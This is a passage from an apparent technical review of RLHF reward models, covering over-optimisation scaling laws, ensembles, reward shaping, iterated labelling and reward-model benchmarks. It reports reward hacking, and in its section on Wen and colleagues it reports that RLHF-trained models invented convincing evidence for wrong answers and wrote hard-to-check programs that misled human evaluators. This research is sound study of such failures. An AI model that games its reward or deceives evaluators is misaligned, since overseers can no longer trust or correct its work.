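Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the classifier's training labels. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments target minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat the dialect or the name of a group as evidence of toxicity. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by repeating the experiment with a corrected classifier. If it is right, a reward model trained on human comparisons isn't automatically safer. Labellers who make the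 same mistakes would pass them on through their comparisons, and collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't help.

### Classifier rewards that people liked

The evidence isn't all against classifiers. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2 on classifier scores and had people compare its outputs with those of the original model. The algorithm samples text, sorts it into five groups by reward, and puts a marker in front of each prompt to tell the model which group's text to imitate. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. After training, the developer always uses the marker for the highest-reward group.

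The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so it works the same with probabilities or log odds. A tiny difference between two near-certain scores can still put texts in different groups, but it can't produce a very large reward.

The toxicity reward came directly from Perspective API. The sentiment reward came from a downloadable classifier trained on film reviews, and the goal was to write positive text. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of comparisons in which people favoured the trained policy, then the share in which they favoured GPT-2. The rest were ties.

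| Quality judged | Toxicity reward | Sentiment reward |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic, or more positive | 21% to 7% | 58% to 4% |
| More relevant and logical | 22% to 14% | 32% to 7% |
| More fluent | 26% to 19% | 36% to 10% |

The sentiment result is striking because the film-review classifier had not been trained on the web text it scored, yet people found the output much happier, more relevant and more fluent. The many ties on toxicity are unsurprising, since the test prompts were non-toxic and often neither model would have written anything offensive. On stories, which were not used in training, people still judged the policy less toxic more often than the other model, by 18% to 6%, with no difference in relevance.

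Text quality depends on the training algorithm as well as the scorer, so the classifier is not always the cause when a policy trained on it writes poorly. Lu and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO on the same Perspective scores. On the original kind of prompt, people rated its text and the new method's as equally toxic, but preferred the new method's for relevance (22% to 14%) and fluency (28% to 18%).

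When the researchers optimised even harder, by training only on the highest-scoring fifth of the samples, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, as measured by Perspective, fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. But the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output also fell, from 0.79 to 0.43, so the text became much more repetitive.

These results are consistent with the 2019 comparison. A policy trained on a classifier can be better than its starting model and still do worse than one trained on human choices, and Lu and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds. They warn that their policy inherits Perspective's biases, but they didn't test whether it had become worse at writing about minority groups or in particular dialects.

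Nobody will be able to repeat the toxicity experiment with the original scorer once Perspective API closes. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Switching to another toxicity classifier changes the reward, so developers will need new human evaluations to find out whether it works as well. The sentiment experiment is easier to repeat because researchers can keep a copy of the classifier.

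### Rewards written by hand

Some goals don't need a classifier or a reward model. Lu and colleagues also rewarded a small GPT-2 model for using a high proportion of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences. People's average rating of overall quality rose from 1.96 to 2.77. An existing training method that directly discourages repetition reached 3.00, and the two together reached 3.87. A simple count works well here because a program can measure repetition directly, and the model was obviously repetitive.

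General helpfulness is much harder to write down. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried anyway, using features that earlier work suggested reward models favour. For an open-ended question, such as how to make a good first impression, their reward is:

reward = (number of words / 100) × (distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences) × relevance to the question

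An existing text-retrieval model scores each answer's relevance to the question. A 200-word answer with no repeated sequences gets a reward of 2.0 times its relevance score, while a 300-word answer in which 80% of the sequences are distinct gets 2.4 times its own. The longer answer therefore gets the higher reward unless it is at least a sixth less relevant. For a question with a definite answer, such as how many films are in a series, the reward drops the length term and replaces relevance with similarity to a reference answer. GPT-4 classifies the questions by type.

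The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO on this reward, on parts of it, and on several published reward models. GPT-4 judged the answers on three benchmarks. The first two results columns give win rates, and the MT-Bench column gives a score out of ten. Average length is for the AlpacaEval answers.

| Reward used in training | Vicuna-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Average length in tokens |
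|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.9% | 3.9 | 126 |
| OpenAssistant reward model | 61.3% | 19.1% | 3.9 | 186 |
| UltraRM-13B | 73.8% | 28.0% | 4.2 | 213 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 79.4% | 29.1% | 4.3 | 220 |
| Length alone | 67.5% | 16.9% | 3.4 | 351 |
| Full hand-written reward | 76.9% | 23.4% | 4.4 | 243 |

The hand-written reward did better than UltraRM, one of the strongest open reward models at the time, on two of the three benchmarks. But GPT-4 judged these answers, not people, and its verdicts may be unreliable. Rewarding length alone beat the OpenAssistant reward model on Vicuna-Bench, even though it made the answers repetitive and less relevant. Kim and Seo take this as a reminder that language models used as judges favour long answers.

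They also tracked the score from StarlingRM, which they treated as the true reward. When the policy was trained on length alone, this score rose for the first 1,000 training steps and then fell, while the length reward kept rising. With the full reward, the score rose throughout the 5,000 steps. This shows that a few simple features can reproduce much of what one reward model favours, but not that people would be satisfied. The comparison included no reward model trained on this policy's own outputs, so it is stronger evidence about published reward models than about custom ones.

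The hand-written reward better preserved the model's other abilities. In a second experiment, Kim and Seo tested the trained policies on many standard language tasks. The starting model scored 34.9, and so did the policy trained on the full hand-written reward. Training on UltraRM lowered the score to 28.8 and training on StarlingRM to 17.3, although the StarlingRM policy had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval. When the researchers assigned question types at random, the policy trained on the hand-written reward scored only 28.4. Much of the protection therefore depended on using reference answers for the right questions, and a developer would need such answers for any new task.

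## Experiments that optimise a reward model too far

Optimising the summarisation reward models improved summaries for longer than optimising ROUGE did, and to a higher peak, but it could also go too far. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less and less while the reward model kept predicting improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

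Each point on that curve needed a new policy and a new round of human labels. Measuring how the curve changes with the size of the reward model or the amount of data would have needed many more of both, so later researchers mostly replaced the human labellers with another model.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard, treating its score as the true quality of a response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use to train the policy.

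One question in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the proxy's highest-scoring answer among 30,000, about potholes, had a good gold score again. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of answers increased.

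Two formulas fit these averages well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and two constants, a and b, that depend on the reward model. The peak is where the slope is zero, and the rest of the table follows from that.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Slope | a − 2b d | a − b − b log d |
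| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

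If the formulas still hold at high enough KL divergence, best-of-N loses all its gain at four times the KL divergence where its gold score peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its own peak. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to degrade it. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

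### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant, which makes the peak's position very sensitive to b. If a is three times b, the peak is at 55 nats. Reducing b by a fifth moves it to about 245 nats and raises the gain there by 69%. In best-of-N, the same reduction moves the peak only from 2.25 to 3.5 nats and raises the gain by 25% if a is unchanged. A developer who estimates b slightly wrong could therefore badly misjudge when to stop reinforcement learning.

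More data also helped, although its effect on a and b was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't change it. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar trend with human labels. Doubling the data raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

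The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

The KL penalty, the usual defence, had only the effect of stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, policies trained with a penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without one, and their proxy scores were more inflated. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, where a penalty prevented a collapse, since stopping early can also prevent one.

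Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise has the same variance as quality, then quality rises by 1 on average when the proxy score rises by 2, so more optimisation still helps. The decline must come from other kinds of error, such as the heavy-tailed or quality-dependent errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed. Gao and colleagues suggest that *a* reflects the ordinary noise and *b* mostly reflects errors on text unlike the reward model's training data.

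### What a gold model leaves out

A gold reward model always gives the same response the same score, and its labels in this experiment contained no mistakes. It is also a language model of the same family as the proxies, so they may share blind spots that people don't have. A policy that exploited a shared blind spot would appear to be improving. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out cases where human labellers choose a response that only appears to be what they want. The experiment treats whatever the gold model prefers as correct, so the curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, not how far those labels depart from people's goals.

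The shape of the reinforcement learning curve doesn't seem to depend on this setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The same formula fits the results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, so over-optimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

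### How far a given number of comparisons will go

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, derive one. Their theory treats each possible response as having an independent, normally distributed true reward. A share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats. The average gain, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, then can't exceed

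√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit comes from how far the policy moves, and the second from how many responses are compared. A policy that moves K nats from a starting model chosen without information about the rewards can gain at most √(2K), even with perfect information about them. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about other responses, so on average the policy can't do better than the best of those 2pM. The highest of n normal draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which gives the second limit.

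Aouad and colleagues also describe a method that achieves at least about 70% of this upper bound when the budget is large. The developer picks about √(2M) responses, compares every pair of them, and has the policy favour the winners. The method still works when the labels are noisy.

Extra comparisons therefore have steeply diminishing returns. If p is 1%, the ceiling with 300,000 comparisons is 4.2 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 12%. Under the theory, K should also increase in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify another 2.3 nats, which in best-of-N means ten times as many samples. A developer can't calculate the right K directly because p is unknown.

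To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M.

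The evidence against faster growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M alone explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than its square root. The two are almost linear functions of each other over this range, so they are hard to tell apart. With noiseless labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. The general pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

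This gives data a new role in the scaling laws, but it describes a ceiling that can only level off, so it doesn't replace the earlier formulas for how fast quality falls once a policy has been optimised too far. The experiment also didn't train any policies or use any human labels. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the result may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels. The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that choose informative pairs as they go, like the one Google DeepMind tested on a Gemma model.

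### Ensembles

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any score on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

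Suppose four of five reward models score a bad response 1 and the fifth wrongly scores it 6, while all five score a decent response 1.8. The bad response's average is 2, so training on the average would favour it. Its lowest score is 1 and its average minus half the variance is 0, both below 1.8, so either cautious rule would favour the decent response. If all five models wrongly scored the bad response 6, all three rules would favour it.

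The test used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, using the plain average led to over-optimisation, but using either cautious rule did not. With flipped labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

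Five reward models also have to score every response. Coste and colleagues consider the extra computing small compared with pretraining one larger model, but *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives the added memory and computing as a reason to look for a lighter method. A more basic weakness is that models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. Flipping labels at random doesn't test for this, because random flips don't push all five models towards the same wrong answer the way a shared human bias would.

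### Reward shaping

Another remedy keeps the reward model unchanged but transforms its score before using it as a reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt from the policy's score, then apply the logistic function σ. This is the log σ transformation described earlier, but without the logarithm, so the reward is the estimated chance of beating the reference and can't exceed 1. A response that beats the reference by 5 points gets 0.993, so the policy gains almost nothing by increasing the margin to 10.

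The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 at the end of one pass through the prompts and at the best point during that pass.

| Reward | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
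| Log σ of the score minus a high reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| σ of the score minus a reference | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of training, the unmodified reward had ruined the policy, while the new method had preserved it. At their best checkpoints, however, all the methods performed about equally well. As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, shaping gave developers more time to stop training but did not improve the best policy. The extra time is still valuable, because finding the best checkpoint requires a judge more trustworthy than the reward model, and human judges are expensive. When the researchers doubled the length of training, the new method still preserved the policy, but averaging weights and rescaling did not.

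Some of the collapse may come from PPO itself. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make this prediction harder. When the researchers switched to GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, the unmodified reward no longer caused a collapse. The win rate slipped late in training, but the reward fell with it. Capping the reward may therefore help partly by stabilising PPO, which would be useful with any scorer. DeepSeek-V3 made all the quality judgements, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree.

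### Fresh comparisons between rounds

Ensembles and shaping both work with the labels a developer already has. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs is supposed to fix the reward model where the policy has started to exploit it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

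d(a − b log d + b log k)

The extra rounds add b · d · log k to the gain. If a is three times b, four rounds would gain about 2.4 times as much as a single round over the distance at which the single round peaks. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, collecting labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, but most of the methods they tested improved little after the third, and none eliminated it by the fourth.

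Design choices within each round made a large difference. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a mixed sample of the same size. Some of this advantage probably comes from quantity alone, since by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was reliable, but it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early over-optimisation. A developer who buys fresh labels but keeps training an over-optimised policy may therefore waste much of the money.

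### Human labels with a known true reward

The experiments with gold models can measure quality exactly but involve no people. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, November 2026), a robotics study, combines exact measurement with human judgments. In simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, the simulator measures how well the robot did, so researchers can train a reward model on human choices between clips and check the results against the simulator's measurements. The study used a planner, a program that chooses actions by search. At each step, the planner takes the plan of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, generates 256 random variations, scores them with the reward model and acts on a weighted average that favours the highest scores. Searching harder means giving the top-scoring plans more of the weight.

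The copied policy opened the drawer in all ten runs without any search. One author then labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores, and judged 55 too close to tell. On the rest, the labels matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the resulting reward model predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy. Hard search against that reward model left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, with the robot pulling about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Hard search with the true reward improved on the copied policy, so the search itself did not cause the failure.

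The 55 undecided pairs seem to cause the problem. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true score, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the decided pairs, even in perfect order, it never opened it. A planner chooses between variations that are nearly alike, which people find hardest to compare. For language models, too, labellers on the Reddit project agreed least about pairs of summaries from the same trained policy.

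Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal these failures. A drawer reward model trained on 500 simulated labels got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Disagreement among the five members of an ensemble also understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Using a cautious ensemble fixed the failure with simulated labels, where the drawer opened in every run, but with human labels it opened in only 1 run in 10.

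Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more. When the researchers kept the total at 500 simulated labels but used half of them on clips of the planner at work, the average score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, above the copied policy's 898. The safest fix overall was to rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals and search only as hard as the reward model's accuracy on those pairs justified, but most of the rankings came from the simulator's true scores, which a real developer wouldn't have. When the author who had labelled the clips also ranked the proposals, the check overrated the reward model, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs until the researchers corrected for ties.

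The study used small networks and simulated robots, and two people provided the drawer labels. Search also helped on one task, opening a window, with every number of labels tried. For language models, the study is best read as showing that accurate human labels can still produce a reward model that fails under optimisation.

### When the people are wrong

None of the remedies above addresses labellers' mistakes. Five reward models trained on the same mistaken labels will agree with one another, and if the policy has fooled the labellers, training on their new comparisons will reward it for doing so.

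Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect by separating whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score it gets in training. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in another, a model of the same size wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and earned bonuses for judging correctly.

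PPO raised approval in all three experiments but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
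| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

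Only one of these experiments used a reward model trained on comparisons. It was an off-the-shelf general model that learned from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from different chatbots. The task-specific model learned from people's judgements of single arguments. In the programming experiment, a rule rather than a learned model gave a point to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

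A 2026 critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributes much of the effect to the setup. The training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the passage. The policy usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it, so they could reward little except persuasive writing.

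The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They then kept the other changes but, as in the original, shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain most of the difference in accuracy, but the fall in accuracy as the reward rose also depended on the older model or the order of reasoning and answering.

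The original paper's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text of the story either. The critics reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. So an experiment meant to isolate human error also used a reward model that lacked the information it needed. One of the original paper's own controls also supports the critics. Models trained on true correctness became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

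The measurements of the evaluators are still valid. People with access to the passage approved more wrong answers after training, and the critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The critics reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task they found a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Their results show that the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but not how often people would be misled if the policy and the reward model could both read the passage.

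## Tests of published reward models and LLM judges

A team that doesn't want to collect comparisons can use a published reward model or an LLM judge instead. Developers mostly choose among these models and judges by benchmark score, which works only if the scores predict training results.

### What a benchmark score measures

*RewardBench*, published in 2024 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, set the format for later tests. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model scores both responses and gets the item right if the better one scores higher, so random guessing would average 50%. The roughly 3,000 items cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026).

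This held-out accuracy measures only whether a scorer ranks finished responses correctly, usually responses that other models wrote. It doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores or how well the scorer handles the odd text that long training can produce.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models and finds that those scoring above 90 on the original RewardBench were not consistently better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. One of them scored 94.3 on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which makes some of the worse responses look more polished, it got 88.9% of the easy pairs right but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

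### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real, previously unpublished chatbot queries, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. In five of the six domains, the scorer has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | Right response | Wrong responses |
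|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | Break the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines an unsuitable request | Comply |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Incorrect answers |

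One maths prompt is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. In the right response the triangle is acute and scalene, and in the three wrong ones it is obtuse. The ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well there if it scores every correct color above every wrong answer and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct colors.

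Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Some domains are easier to game than others. Every safety item pairs one refusal with three responses that comply, so a scorer that simply favoured refusals would do very well. In the factuality domain, the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude to label which responses were accurate and dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed, which may give language models used as judges a small advantage.

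The researchers then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. They had Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and chat. For each prompt, they graded the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The reward models' average performance correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

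The benchmark is therefore a good guide for best-of-N, with two reservations. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to generate the responses, because stronger models were right so often that the choice of reward model mattered little.

### Seventeen training runs

The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model separately against 17 reward models, then measured each trained model's average score on nine tasks. Before training, the model averaged 54.1.

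The researchers call twelve of the reward models on-policy because they started from a Tulu model and trained on prompts like those in the PPO runs. Three of these trained on preferences that the researchers had deliberately reversed. Two other models started from Tulu but trained only on a separate dataset from Skywork, a Chinese AI company. The last three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
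|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, matching prompts (9 runs) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, reversed preferences (3 runs) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu, other prompts (2 runs) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct (3 runs) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. The model that scored 49.8 produced as good a policy as the model that scored 68.7. The Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 responses, but they were poor at training the policy. The top scorer, at 72.9, raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Excluding the three models with reversed preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7.

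The lineage effect is surprising because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same base model. One of the Llama reward models was trained on exactly the same preference data as some of the Tulu ones, so the data can't explain its weaker result. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap either.

Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause. They found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, but it isn't obvious why this would help in training. The result does fit the proof by Razin and colleagues that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy. The evidence on prompts is weaker, because the Skywork dataset also differs in size and in how its makers chose the preferences.

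Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to train their own model with a leading reward model's data and settings rather than reuse its checkpoint. This supports custom training, but not necessarily human comparisons. Tulu's preference dataset consists of about 270,000 judgements by GPT-4o, and most of the reward models that worked well were trained on no other preferences. The researchers report each run's best checkpoint, so the results don't show which reward models would have stayed useful longest under heavy optimisation.

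### Votes from chatbot users

The RewardBench 2 runs measured success on standard tasks, whereas *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. The researchers took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to score 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the preferred response in a pair. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model during training itself. They then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena without naming them and collected 12,190 votes.

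| Reward model that chose the preferred responses | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| *None (original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct)* | *1178* |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron 4 340B | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the bottom four can't be distinguished from the original model. A team that trained with one of those four reward models would have seen no clear improvement, even though the reward model ranked near the top of the leaderboard. The largest gain was a modest 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes against the original model.

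RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. The nine models all came from near the top of the benchmark, where differences in score are small, so it could still separate good reward models from bad ones even if it fails to rank the good ones.

Frick and colleagues used the results to design a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and, for 2,555 prompts, responses that a program can check for correctness. Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena results best, and they report an overall correlation of 0.77. But they tried many combinations of metric and subject on only nine models, so some would have fitted well by chance. The votes in the benchmark also came from the same website as those in the experiment.

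In these DPO tests, it mattered little whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. A Skywork reward model from the policy's own family did not improve the policy, while the smaller InternLM2 model, from an unrelated family, was among the best. In DPO, the reward model only ranks responses that the original policy has already written. PPO gives the policy many more chances to exploit a reward model's mistakes, which may be why a mismatch between families did more damage in the Tulu runs.

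### Preferences of one user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well published reward models and judges predict what a particular person wants. It used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that the user cared about. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human annotators gave both answers high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the ones that avoided the user's points scored a little lower.

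The best result in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash used as a judge. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model got between 66.6% and 71.9%. These scorers saw only the question and the answers, not the user's history, so part of their success probably comes from the small difference in general quality. Adding the raw history to the prompt made performance worse. Having another model first turn the history into a list of likely requirements worked better.

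Ma and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark predicts training results better than earlier personalised benchmarks. They trained a small policy with PPO against each of six reward models, and the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and training results was 0.37. A random ordering of six models would give a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. For best-of-16 sampling, the correlation was 0.26.

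### Building Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that topped the RewardBench 2 table in 2025, is still competitive. In a comparison from June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) lists it at 84.1, the highest of the trained reward models, and lists a 70-billion-parameter competitor at 76.5. The Skywork model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss but differs from the others in its training data.

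The Skywork team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and spent most of its effort deciding which labels to trust. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. Language models then labelled these pairs, with the most similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

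The second stage was fully automated. It compared the existing labels on the remaining pairs with the predictions of two reward models, the best one so far and one trained only on human-checked data. Language models resolved many of the disagreements. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

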